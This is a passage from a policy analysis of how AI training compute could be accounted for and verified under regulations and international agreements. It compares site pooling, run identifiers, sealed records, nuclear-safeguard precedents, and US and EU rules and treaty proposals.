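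Suppose one site trains the trillion-weight model for an hour on 1,000 H100s and another on 20,000. At 40% utilization, the first performs 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP and the second 2.9 × 10^22. Both then send a 2 TB update. A verifier who measured only the traffic would see no difference between the sites, although one did 20 times as much computation.

Traffic is most useful for recognising the first method. A steady flow of 1.6 Tbit/s between two campuses is hard to explain as customers using a chatbot, and the fibre to carry it takes time to lay. The verifier could reasonably ask the operator what the link is for, but couldn't confirm the answer from the amount of traffic alone.

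Hourly synchronisation is easier to miss. If the sites exchange everything at once, a 100 Gbit/s link will be full for 160 seconds every hour, and a regular pulse like that at two sites would suggest they were working together. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* notes that DiLoCo's infrequent exchanges still use a lot of bandwidth, but the paper's method moves part of the exchange into the background. Google's fragments spread the data over every step, which would turn the pulse into a steady flow of a few gigabits per second. An operator could deliberately do the same by sending the update slowly.

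The destination of a site's traffic can also be misleading. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American internet company, rather than connecting to one another directly. A monitor at a participant's site would have recorded traffic with Cloudflare, whose services millions of websites use, but not the other participants' addresses.

A cap on bandwidth would stop the first method more reliably than the second. At 1 Gbit/s per site, a full update would take about 4.4 hours to send, so synchronising at every step would be impractical. The compressed 27 GB update would take less than four minutes. A cap tight enough to prevent training with updates that small would also interfere with most ordinary uses of the site.

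Recording a fingerprint of all traffic, as in the proposal described earlier, would give the verifier more evidence. If both sites are declared, their records should contain matching fingerprints for the same transfer, and the operator can be required to show which run it belonged to. If the second site is secret, the verifier has only the declared site's record. The operator would then have to explain the transfer without mentioning the secret site, perhaps by calling it a backup, and the verifier would have to test that explanation.

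### Combining the sites into one unit

One remedy is to put all the sites in a single account, as INFCIRC/153 lets nuclear inspectors do. For compute, this would make exchanges between the sites internal to the account, so nobody would have to report each one. The verifier could compare the whole run with the total chip-hours the sites supplied, without first dividing the run among them.

Combining the sites' accounts works well for a fixed group of sites under one operator. If two reference campuses train a model together, their combined account totals 144 million chip-hours a month. A 10^26 FLOP run at 40% utilization should use about 69 million of them.

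But a larger unit again hides where the unexplained time is. If 5% of the chip-hours at ten campuses are unexplained, the combined gap is 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP a month, enough for half of one campus to be doing secret work. The verifier should therefore keep the site accounts as well.

It is also hard to decide which sites belong in the group. Microsoft says it has connected its Fairwater sites to older supercomputers and to its wider network of data centers, so a unit that included every connected site could cover most of the company's data centers. Counting only sites joined by fast links would give a smaller group but miss low-communication training, which can use ordinary internet connections.

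The chips used in a training run may also change while it is under way. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested what they call scavenging, in which a run adds spare chips when they are available and releases them later. They started with four groups of chips and at times used as many as 16, imitating a daily cycle of spare capacity. If the accounting unit followed the run, its boundary would move every day, violating the requirement that it stay fixed.

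A combined account is even harder to produce when the sites have different owners. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, with an average of 16.9 in each round. No operator controlled all the participants' chips, so none could have declared them all. If the sites are in different countries, the governments also have to agree on who is responsible for a gap in the account.

### Giving each run an identifier

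The other remedy keeps the sites' boundaries and labels the work done at each site by training run. The developer registers a run and receives an identifier. Each contributing site then reports the identifier with its chip-hours, the amount of training data it processed, its starting and final checkpoints, and whether it trained the model or generated samples. A central body adds up the reports.

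For an ordinary language model, the training compute is roughly

FLOP = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

Suppose four campuses train the trillion-weight model on 16.7 trillion tokens. At 40% utilization, their reports might look like this.

| Campus | Tokens, trillions | FLOP | Chip-hours, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 25.0 |
| B | 5.0 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 20.8 |
| C | 4.0 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 16.7 |
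| D | 1.7 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.9 |
| Whole run | 16.7 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 69.4 |

No campus reaches 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the identifier shows that the run has reached 10^26 across all sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* already sets its limits per training run. It would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22, wherever the chips are.

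Developers may already collect much of the information these accounts need. In Google's system, each group of chips regularly reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed, because the central program uses these figures to decide how much weight to give each group's update. The system can also log the order of events so that engineers can replay a run exactly. A verifier couldn't simply trust these records, because the operator controls them.

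DiLoCo's method of combining updates also lets a verifier check for undeclared sites, because the new shared weights are computed from the old ones and every participant's contribution. If the operator declares four contributions, the verifier can combine them with the old weights and compare the result with the declared new weights. The two should match, but they won't if a fifth site secretly took part.

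The operator could get around this by adding the secret site's contribution to campus A's. To detect that, the verifier would have to repeat a short segment of campus A's work, so campus A should save checkpoints during each round. Lidin and colleagues describe a less demanding check, used for Covenant-72B to guard against dishonest participants. A validator tested whether each update improved the model more on that participant's assigned data than on other data. This can expose copied or useless updates, but it doesn't measure how many chip-hours went into them.

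These checks are harder with the first method. If every site sends 2 TB every ten seconds, saving all the contributions would take about 17,000 TB of storage per site each day. The operator would probably save only occasional checkpoints, so the verifier would again need measurements at each site to confirm how the work was divided.

An operator could also request two identifiers to present one large run as two smaller ones. Matching the runs' checkpoints would expose this, as it would for a job that moves between sites. If the operator claims that the second run started from random weights, the verifier can repeat its first training steps to check. Samples generated for the run need to be linked in a similar way to the model that produced them. Otherwise, the operator could register the sampling as an unrelated inference service.

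Even the check for a missing contribution works only if the operator declares the run. Baker and colleagues treat finding large decentralised collections of chips as a separate task.

### Does distribution defeat limits on sites?

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that single large data centers have appealed to regulators because they are easy to detect and few organisations own them. Training at dispersed company sites or over the internet could weaken both advantages.

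The draft treaty would allow up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Each participant in the INTELLECT-1 training run needed only eight H100s, so if they were all in different places, none would have broken the limit. But Epoch AI estimates that the run used 6 × 10^22 FLOP, six times the level at which the treaty would require approval.

A larger run could also use small sites. To complete 10^26 FLOP in a year, an operator needs about 7,900 H100s at 40% utilization. If the penalty for using more participants continues to grow at the rate Epoch AI cites, spreading the run across 20 sites would take about 1.8 times as many chips, or roughly 14,200. Each site would then have about 710 chips and an IT load of about 1 MW, far below the 100 MW at which sites become easier to find. The penalty could be smaller, as Google's results suggest, or larger for a model of this size.

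The opposing view is that such runs are expensive and still far behind the frontier. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips normally have to synchronise several times a second, so distance is a serious obstacle. Low-communication methods have since reduced this problem, but getting enough chips remains difficult. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest internet training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional ones. Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, more than most of these internet runs, but reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 200 times as much compute.

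Internet training has been growing by about 20 times a year, compared with five times for frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that internet training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held, but doubts that they will. It compares training networks with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, and with the computers that run Bitcoin, and concludes that the networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. It considers them unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Frontier companies have little reason to use the method because they can afford more efficient data centers.

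Those companies are more likely to connect large sites with their own fibre. Epoch AI expects them to prefer a single campus while they can get enough power, and to spread a run over several sites when it needs around 10 GW. Each site in its hypothetical network draws at least 300 MW, so splitting the run would not hide the sites from satellites or utilities. The verifier's difficulty would be adding up the computation done at all of them.

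A government that wanted to hide a run is the harder case, because it wouldn't depend on volunteers and could choose many small sites over a few efficient ones. It would still need the chips, and at the draft treaty's estimate of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the 14,200 in the example would cost more than $400 million. Spreading them across small sites wouldn't explain their absence from a chip register. But the register would have to be very nearly complete to reveal that absence, because 14,200 chips are less than 0.1% of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier chips.

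## How much detail can operators declare without giving away secrets?

Operators could declare how many chips each campus has without giving away much, because outsiders can already estimate the number. Detailed records of how those chips are used are far more sensitive, since they could show a rival when a developer is training a new model and how large the run will be. Operators could seal those records and open only randomly chosen parts, or let equipment at the site check them and report only yes or no. But nobody has yet shown that such a system would be secure between rival states.

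### What a rival could learn

| Declaration | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| List of chips with serial numbers and dates | Suppliers, delivery times, failure rates and spare stock |
| Map of racks and their connections | Cluster design and the largest job it can run |
| Chip-hours used in each hour | Start, size and end of each training run |
| Number of chips on a campus | Little that outsiders can't already estimate |

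Someone who compares chip lists from two quarters can see which serial numbers have disappeared. At the failure rate used earlier, the reference campus would replace about 110 chips a quarter. A jump to 500, all from one delivery, would point to a bad batch. If the maker numbers its chips in sequence, a long list could also help a rival estimate total production.

Hourly usage figures are more revealing. Suppose they show the reference campus switching from many small jobs to one steady job on all 100,000 chips on 1 March. A competitor who assumes 40% utilization can calculate that the run will reach 10^26 FLOP on about 30 March. If the job stops after a week, the competitor may guess that something went wrong.

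A campus total reveals much less. Satellite estimates would already put the reference campus at between 71,000 and 140,000 chips, so an exact number only narrows the range. A series of exact totals would show how fast the operator is buying chips, but the operator could share the exact totals with the verifier and publish rounded ones.

Declaring precise locations is also a security risk. A campus is too large to hide, but a map that links each hall to its chips, power feeds and cooling could help a saboteur or a military planner choose a target. It might also show a thief which building holds a valuable model. Inspectors need a rack's position only when they are about to visit it, so the operator could keep the full map on site and show them the relevant part.

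### The European Union's reporting scheme

The EU already collects data from individual data centers, but the European Commission may publish only totals for each member state and for the whole EU, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024). The scheme applies to sites with at least 500 kW of IT power, enough for about 360 chips at 1.4 kW each. According to CMS's *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres*, operators report each site's name, location and owner, and how much of its power and cooling equipment they have duplicated. Every year they also report figures such as energy and water use.

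A disputed clause in EU law obliges the Commission and national governments to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, report that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope both proposed this protection in early 2024, in identical wording. The Commission's first draft already limited publication to totals, but the two also wanted to block freedom of information requests. According to Schmidt and Joyner, the final text followed their proposal almost word for word. The News' *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* reports that the Commission denied copying it verbatim.

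Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, and some also said it conflicts with the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called on the Commission to scrap the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

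Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission fears operators would stop reporting if it published individual figures. But even with the promise of secrecy, only about 770 sites, 36% of those eligible, had reported, and the Commission considered only 80% of their data reliable. Confidentiality may make operators more willing to report, but it isn't enough to get complete and reliable data.

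The Commission has since moved towards publishing a few figures for each site. In September 2026 it announced a rating scheme that would give every data center a label showing, among other things, its PUE, the ratio of total power to IT power (National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026)). The labels would be public, and the first would appear by 15 August 2027, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinise the scheme.

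Even a PUE figure can help outsiders estimate computing capacity. In the earlier example, a campus drawing 168 MW could have between 120 and 154 MW of IT power, depending on its overhead. A published PUE of 1.2 would narrow that to about 140 MW. National totals can also reveal individual figures. If two companies own all the large data centers in a small country, each can subtract its own figures from the total to get the other's.

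The EU scheme mainly keeps data from the public and competitors, and the authorities still receive it. An international agreement would be harder because the verifier would work partly for a rival government.

### The secrecy rules for nuclear inspectors

The IAEA's INFCIRC/153 protects secrets by limiting both what inspectors collect and who can see it. Besides the limits mentioned earlier, such as reading sensitive design documents only on the state's premises, paragraph 5 bars the agency from passing what it learns to any other state, organization or person. As exceptions, the agency can give specific information to its governing board and to staff who need it for their work, and it can publish summaries if the states concerned agree. Under paragraph 9, a state can reject a proposed inspector, but the board may step in if repeated refusals impede inspections.

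A separate procedure covers military secrets. Under paragraph 14, a state can withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that its treaty commitments allow. It must tell the agency how much material is outside safeguards, but it doesn't have to reveal classified information about the activity. Safeguards apply again when the material returns to peaceful use.

A compute agreement could similarly list military chips without examining their workloads. The parties would have to limit the number of exempt chips, because one exempt building could hold enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run.

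### Inspecting around a secret hall

Inspectors at uranium enrichment plants had to work around a process they weren't allowed to see. A gas centrifuge plant spins uranium gas to increase the share of uranium-235, the isotope used in reactor fuel and some bombs. The centrifuges are linked in groups called cascades. Their design is commercially sensitive and could help others make weapons.

Inspectors can check a good deal from outside the cascade hall, because the uranium and the uranium-235 must both balance:

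feed = product + tails

feed × U-235 share = product × U-235 share + tails × U-235 share

*Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) gives the example of a plant that enriches natural uranium from 0.711% uranium-235 to 5%, leaving depleted uranium, called tails, with 0.34%. From 1,000 kg of natural uranium, the plant should make about 80 kg of enriched product and 920 kg of tails. Inspectors can check this by weighing and sampling the cylinders, without seeing the centrifuges.

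But an operator could also run undeclared uranium through the plant. If the operator records neither its arrival nor its departure, the declared quantities still balance. The operator might also rearrange the pipes to make highly enriched uranium. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview from PNNL, an American national laboratory, a former inspector recalls being refused entry to the Dutch plant at Almelo. He says inspectors who stayed outside couldn't give any assurance that the operator wasn't diverting uranium or enriching it further.

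Disagreements over access and other basic questions delayed a standard approach to inspecting centrifuge plants for more than a decade, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017). The project brought the six countries with centrifuge technology together with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate. They reached a compromise in early 1983. At plants up to a certain size, inspectors would work outside the cascade halls 12 to 15 times a year and inside them 4 to 12 times, according to Boyer and colleagues. The operator had to admit them to the halls within two hours, even if they arrived unannounced. The same rules were meant to apply to every country with the technology, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*, so no operator would have to show more than its competitors.

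*Implementing Safeguards-by-Design at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Laughter, McCowan and colleagues, 2012) describes how inspectors work inside these plants. They follow a route that keeps sensitive machines out of sight, and compare the pipes with photographs that stay at the plant. They wipe surfaces to collect uranium particles, and usually measure only whether the gas in the product pipes is below 20% enrichment. The operator can cover equipment or switch off displays.

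Boyer and colleagues note that the 1983 compromise left out undeclared feed, and that the IAEA didn't seriously address timely detection of this kind of misuse until 2005.

### Can a data hall be closed off in the same way?

An operator can close off a data hall if the verifier only needs to know what is in it. Inspectors could monitor its doors, as described earlier, and occasionally walk a fixed route to count the stock. The hall would resemble the special area that a state can request around a commercially sensitive nuclear process.

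This doesn't work as well for checking how the chips are used. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) lists misuse of an enrichment plant as a separate problem from diversion of its uranium. A data hall is easier to misuse without leaving evidence, because an operator can stop a forbidden training job in seconds and erase the chips' memory. At an enrichment plant, rearranging a cascade's pipes within two hours would be difficult, and uranium particles may remain on surfaces after the work has ended.

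The test for 20% enrichment is also hard to replicate for AI compute. Inspectors can check enrichment by measuring the radiation from a pipe, but power readings from a data hall don't reliably show which computation took place. To determine whether a hall trained a model above the limit, inspectors would need monitoring equipment with access to much of the information the operator wants to protect.

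A verifier could still accept a closed hall if it was too small to matter. At 40% utilization, a hall with 5,000 H100s couldn't reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP within a year, but two such halls together could exceed it. A single hall could also reach the limit in about 19 months by saving checkpoints, so even a small hall couldn't stay closed indefinitely.

### Sealed declarations

Some nuclear plants use a simple kind of sealed declaration. Boyer and colleagues describe a "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer in which the operator records the plant's status every day. Inspectors open it during surprise visits and check that day's entries. The operator has to keep cylinders on site long enough for inspectors to have a good chance of checking them. In the paper's example, cylinders would have to stay for 32 days with six visits a year, or 11 with 18 visits.

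Operators can keep records of the work for inspection, since chip-hours themselves can't be stored. At the end of each hour, the operator could give the verifier a hash of that hour's record. If the verifier later asks for the record, the operator hands it over and the verifier recalculates the hash. Any change to the record would produce a different hash.

The operator also has to include a secret random number in each record before hashing it. Without that number, the verifier could work out what the record says if it contained only the number of busy chips on the reference campus, by hashing every number from 0 to 100,000 and seeing which hash matched.

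A sealed record still reveals when the operator made it. If the operator seals one record per job, the verifier can count the jobs, so sealing records of a standard size at fixed times would be better. An operator could also seal a false record, so the verifier needs other evidence to compare it with.

### Opening a random part

The verifier can check a random sample of records instead of opening them all. Suppose the operator has falsified 5% of the 720 hourly records in a month and the verifier can recognise a false one. Opening 60 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, while leaving more than 90% of the records sealed.

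But this protects short jobs better than long ones. The 60 records would be 12 hours apart on average, so the verifier could tell when a month-long training run started to within about a day. Opening the records of only a few racks wouldn't help much, because a run that uses the whole campus would appear in almost every rack. The verifier would also accumulate opened records, and would have 720 of them after a year.

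### Checking the records on site

Equipment at the data center could check the records without showing them to the verifier. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a system roughly like this.

1. Simple devices on the network cables copy the traffic and calculate its hashes.
2. The verifier receives the signed hashes, while the operator keeps the traffic or a way to reproduce it.
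3. The verifier chooses a random part to check.
4. The operator loads that part into an isolated computer at the site.
5. The computer analyses it and gives an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand.

Confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. Several different processors repeat the critical calculations, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. The draft suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data, could replace the isolated computer once the technique is mature enough.

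The answers can also leak information. If the computer gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers a month, they can carry at most 1,000 bits, even if someone has rigged it. Copying the 2 TB model from earlier examples would take 16 trillion bits. But a single bit could answer a sensitive question, such as whether a military project used a particular model.

Equipment that has been tampered with might also leak data through its fibre link, radio signals or sound, and a rival could try to recruit an inspector. The draft's defences include wiping the computer's memory, using sensors that can send only an alarm, and choosing inspectors from different backgrounds and having them watch one another.

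False alarms can also expose secrets. A mismatch might result from cheating, a hardware fault or an error in the analysis software. The draft calls for an agreed procedure in which the operator reveals more at each step until the cause is clear. An operator might reasonably worry that the verifier would raise alarms just to see more.

### Does more assurance always expose more?

In August 2026, Mark Daley argued in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, that detailed disclosure may give away secrets. His example is a US-China agreement that requires each side to declare any training run above a certain size in advance. To check compliance, a monitor might want information about the chips, their connections, their utilization, the network traffic and the work itself. Together, these could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks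 are and which sites do national security work.

Daley thinks solving one of these problems can make another worse. Hiding details leaves uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more inspections. Better analysis software makes cheating easier to detect, but also lets a rival infer more from the same data. Even a series of summary statements might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

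Negotiations over a complete nuclear test ban in 1963 faced a similar conflict between verification and secrecy. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections could help distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but they also created opportunities for spying. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Daley's answer is "filterability", which means that monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. He considers the approach unproven for frontier compute against a hostile state.

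Designers of confidential verification are more optimistic. Baker and colleagues, writing a year before Daley, also warn that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They would limit verification to large-scale computing, thoroughly vet the monitoring devices and use methods that keep models, data and code confidential. They found plausible ways to address every implementation problem they identified. But they say that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested, and that until much more research is done, states could probably get around the hardware-based methods.

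*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that random checks can deter a state from cheating secretly without exposing most of its records, because the state would have to avoid detection every time. This is a good reply to the claim that more assurance always requires more disclosure, but it doesn't address what a rival can infer from the answers to those checks over several years.

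Operators could reduce that risk by sending the same kind of statement every month, regardless of what their chips did. A statement confirming only that the campus stayed within its limit doesn't show when a training run began. This would work less well in Daley's example, because each side has to declare its large runs in advance.

The rules also affect how much the equipment must examine. The draft argues that totals such as training FLOP aren't enough to enforce rules on which models people may run or what they may use them for. It therefore calls for evidence that identifies every piece of AI work. A simple compute limit would be easier to verify confidentially.

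### What pooling sites can hide

Operators could also protect details by declaring one total for several sites. But the total can hide a loss at one of the sites.

Suppose an operator runs the same software on five campuses like the reference campus. Errors in the assumed utilization affect all five similarly, so the unexplained share at each normally varies between 2% and 6% from month to month. One month, the accounts look like this:

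| Campus | Available chip-hours, millions | Unexplained, millions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72.0 | 2.9 | 4.0% |
| B | 72.0 | 2.7 | 3.8% |
| C | 72.0 | 6.5 | 9.0% |
| D | 72.0 | 3.0 | 4.2% |
| E | 72.0 | 2.8 | 3.9% |
| All five | 360.0 | 17.9 | 5.0% |

The combined share of 5.0% is within the normal range. In the separate accounts, campus C stands out because it has about 3.6 million more unexplained chip-hours than the others, the amount 5,000 chips supply in a month.

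The operator could keep the campus figures sealed and let the verifier open one randomly chosen campus's account each month. If campus C's gap continued for a year, the verifier would have about a 93% chance of opening that campus's account at least once. A computer at one of the sites could instead compare all five figures every month and report only whether any campus differed from the others by more than an agreed amount. That would expose the gap in the first month without showing the verifier any campus's figures.

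## Which units do existing rules and treaty proposals use?

Governments have mostly used the data center, or a cluster of machines inside one, as the unit for AI compute, while proposals range from the single chip to the whole company. The choice depends partly on what the rule limits. Inspectors can enforce a limit on holding chips by finding and counting hardware, but a limit on training has to apply to the work wherever it runs. Each definition fails at least one of the five tests for a compute unit: its transfers are visible, its stock can be counted, its boundary is fixed, that boundary surrounds the activity of concern, and it exposes few secrets.

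### Clusters that companies had to report

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster", as quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data center, had network links faster than 100 Gbit/s and could together perform 10^20 operations per second.

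That is the combined speed of the reference campus's 100,000 H100s in a 16-bit format, or of 50,000 H100s in an 8-bit format, which doubles each chip's speed. The definition suits a government that wants to know who has the hardware to train the largest models.

Its weakness is that the capacity must be in a single data center, although a training run can use several. The reference campus as a whole reaches the threshold, but if each of its five buildings counts as a data center, each has only a fifth of the necessary capacity and the owner would have nothing to report.

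By January 2024, the Commerce Department had begun to require reports, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced*. In September, its export-control agency, BIS, proposed making them routine. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that "covered U.S. persons" would have reported every quarter and answered follow-up questions.

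Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes a proposal under which companies would have reported models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They would also have reported clusters with the same capacity as in the executive order but with network links of at least 300 Gbit/s. The reports would have covered plans for the next six months. Because the proposal covered models as well as clusters, a training run of more than 10^26 operations distributed across several clusters would have been reportable even if no single cluster was large enough.

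Akin Gump lists no requirement that the machines share a data center. Without one, how far a cluster extends depends on how a regulator measures bandwidth. By the earlier estimate, each GPU at Meta's 83,000-GPU site could send about 22 GB/s, or 180 Gbit/s, to other buildings. Those links would meet a 100 Gbit/s threshold but not a 300 Gbit/s one if bandwidth is measured per GPU, though they might meet both if it is measured per cable.

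The proposal would not have limited what anyone could own or train, but Dorsey & Whitney's *AI Models and Computing Clusters Reporting* (2024) notes that the information could have led to further regulation of cross-border AI work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) set a public comment deadline of 11 October 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule.

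Even a final rule would have been a poor basis for stock accounts. The threshold was so high that an operator could have removed chips from the reports by moving them from a reportable cluster to several smaller ones.

A later American definition uses electricity. The White House's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, covers facilities that need more than 100 MW of "new load" for AI. This threshold works for deciding which construction projects get faster permits, but it would be a poor accounting unit because an operator can greatly increase a site's computing capacity by installing newer chips without adding load.

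### Places where chips may be kept

The Data Center Validated End User programme was the closest thing in American export rules to a material balance area. BIS approved data centers abroad in advance, so exporters could send them controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, operators had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the ordinary recordkeeping rules for exporters don't require inventory logs.

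With two successive reports, BIS could compare the opening and closing stock and use the logs to explain the difference, which would help it detect chips that had left an approved site. But an inventory doesn't show what the chips were doing, so the unit fails the test of enclosing the activity of concern. The reports were also six months apart, long enough for 5,000 missing H100s to perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. BIS removed the programme in November 2026.

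In his 2023 study of nuclear arms control, Baker describes a much broader system, though he says it isn't a policy suggestion. States would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and declare the machines that make such chips. They could keep data-center chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites and places that destroy old chips, except for limited periods in transit. If an inspector found a large batch of these chips anywhere else, that would be a violation, regardless of what the chips were being used for.

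Baker built the system mainly from methods that states have already accepted for nuclear weapons and materials. Inspectors would check that reported chips were present and search for unreported ones, including in rooms that supposedly contained none. They would watch the exits during a search so that staff couldn't remove chips. Sites might have to hold chips for a minimum time so that inspectors had a chance to check them, as enrichment plants do with cylinders.

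He also estimates how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year. His sampling formula gives almost the same results as the one used earlier for a single campus. Suppose a violation uses 10,000 of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier chips for a year, which is enough for a run of just over 10^26 FLOP if the chips are H100s. Inspectors would have to examine about 4,650 chips for a 90% chance of detecting it. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, a violation would take only 80 H100s, and inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips. Baker's rough estimate for the IAEA is 140,000 items a year.

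His chip accounts fail the same test as the export programme's inventories, so he relies on mechanisms built into the chips to check training. The accounts support those mechanisms by recording where the chips are, so that inspectors can examine them for tampering.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restricts the location of clusters instead of individual chips. States would have 120 days to bring every "covered chip cluster" into declared facilities. They would update a register of the chips and their connections at least every 90 days. Any transfer would require 14 days' notice to an international technical body and its approval.

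These rules make chips easier to find, but a declared facility could still break the treaty's training limits. At 40% utilization, the reference campus would reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about four minutes, and the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. So the treaty also needs its on-site checks of how the chips are used.

The treaty's drafters set the upper limit slightly below the compute used to train models that were near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They don't claim to know how much compute makes a model dangerous, and they chose a low number to allow for better algorithms. Monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP because hobbyists are unlikely to reach that by accident and models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP because many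 models above the upper limit are already public.

The treaty counts either the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer couldn't halve the total by training in an 8-bit format.

### When do separate chips count as one cluster?

The treaty defines a covered cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as networked if they meet any one of these conditions:

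- They are in the same place.
- The total bandwidth between separate machines is more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

The executive order required both a single data center and fast links, which made its definition narrow. Under the treaty, either would be enough. Three servers with eight H100s each would form a covered cluster just by being in the same building. A Vera Rubin tray, with four GPUs that each match about four H100s, is already at the limit.

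The bandwidth condition applies only above the speed of internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary users wouldn't meet it by accident. The last condition has no minimum speed, so it also covers low-communication training. INTELLECT-1's participants would therefore have counted as one cluster, even though each was below the size limit.

The size limit alone would be easy to get around. According to the treaty's commentary, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming an 8-bit format and 50% utilization. In a 16-bit format at 40% utilization, they would take about five years, but five hidden groups of 16 could do it in one year if they worked together without losing efficiency. The memory limit of 1,280 GB, the total for 16 H100s, is another precaution against this kind of distributed training.

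The drafters think a higher limit would be easier to enforce. They think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce, though they say it might have to fall to eight.

Better algorithms could force the limit of 16 H100-equivalents much lower. The drafters cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep up, the limit would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. The treaty also restricts AI research to try to prevent this.

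A covered cluster has no fixed boundary. An owner can create a cluster by starting a shared job on chips in several places, and dissolve it by stopping the job. No chip or cable has to move, so a verifier who only counts hardware wouldn't notice. The declared facility has a more stable boundary, so it is a better unit for the stock account.

The treaty would also protect secrets poorly. Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, a state would have to report all the code and data, and inspectors representing the United States and China would have to approve the run. Inspectors couldn't remove data from the site, but they could still learn a lot about a developer's methods.

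### Checking use at a data center's edge

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, mostly treats data centers "as the primary governable and verifiable unit of computational hardware". The aim is to let a state prove that its AI work follows agreed rules without revealing the work itself. Data centers suit this aim because inspectors can check their hardware and doors with established methods, and equipment can record the data that enters and leaves. Recording all the data that chips exchange inside a pod would be impractical because of the volume.

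Their proposal resembles the confidential checking system described earlier, in which the verifier receives only fingerprints of the data. The main difference is that the checking happens in a neutral data center that both sides have inspected. The operator later sends the encrypted original data there, and computers check it against the fingerprints and the rules, report the result to both sides and delete the data.

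An operator could get information past the monitored boundary by hiding it in the last digits of numbers that look like noise, so Harack and colleagues don't rely on the boundary alone. They also say the method isn't sufficient for AI systems that use outside tools such as the internet, as many now do.

A single data center is also too small a unit for a training run that uses several. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that an agreement must cover small data centers as well as large ones. This solves the problem only if the verifier can find the small ones and link their records.

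One proposed unit for military users is a small data center built into a shipping container, whose location the verifier wouldn't know. Both sides would inspect the data center, seal it and connect sensors that could report tampering. The owner could then take it anywhere, as long as the container stayed in contact. Losing contact for an agreed time could trigger a new inspection.

This would protect the location much better than a register of sites, but inspectors couldn't visit the container to count its chips. They would have to trust the seals and sensors, or ask the owner to bring it back. The sensors could also reveal the location. A rival might set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and use the time at which the sensors reacted to work out where the container was. Harack and colleagues suggest shielding and less precise sensors, and call the whole idea highly speculative.

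### A ledger for the whole company

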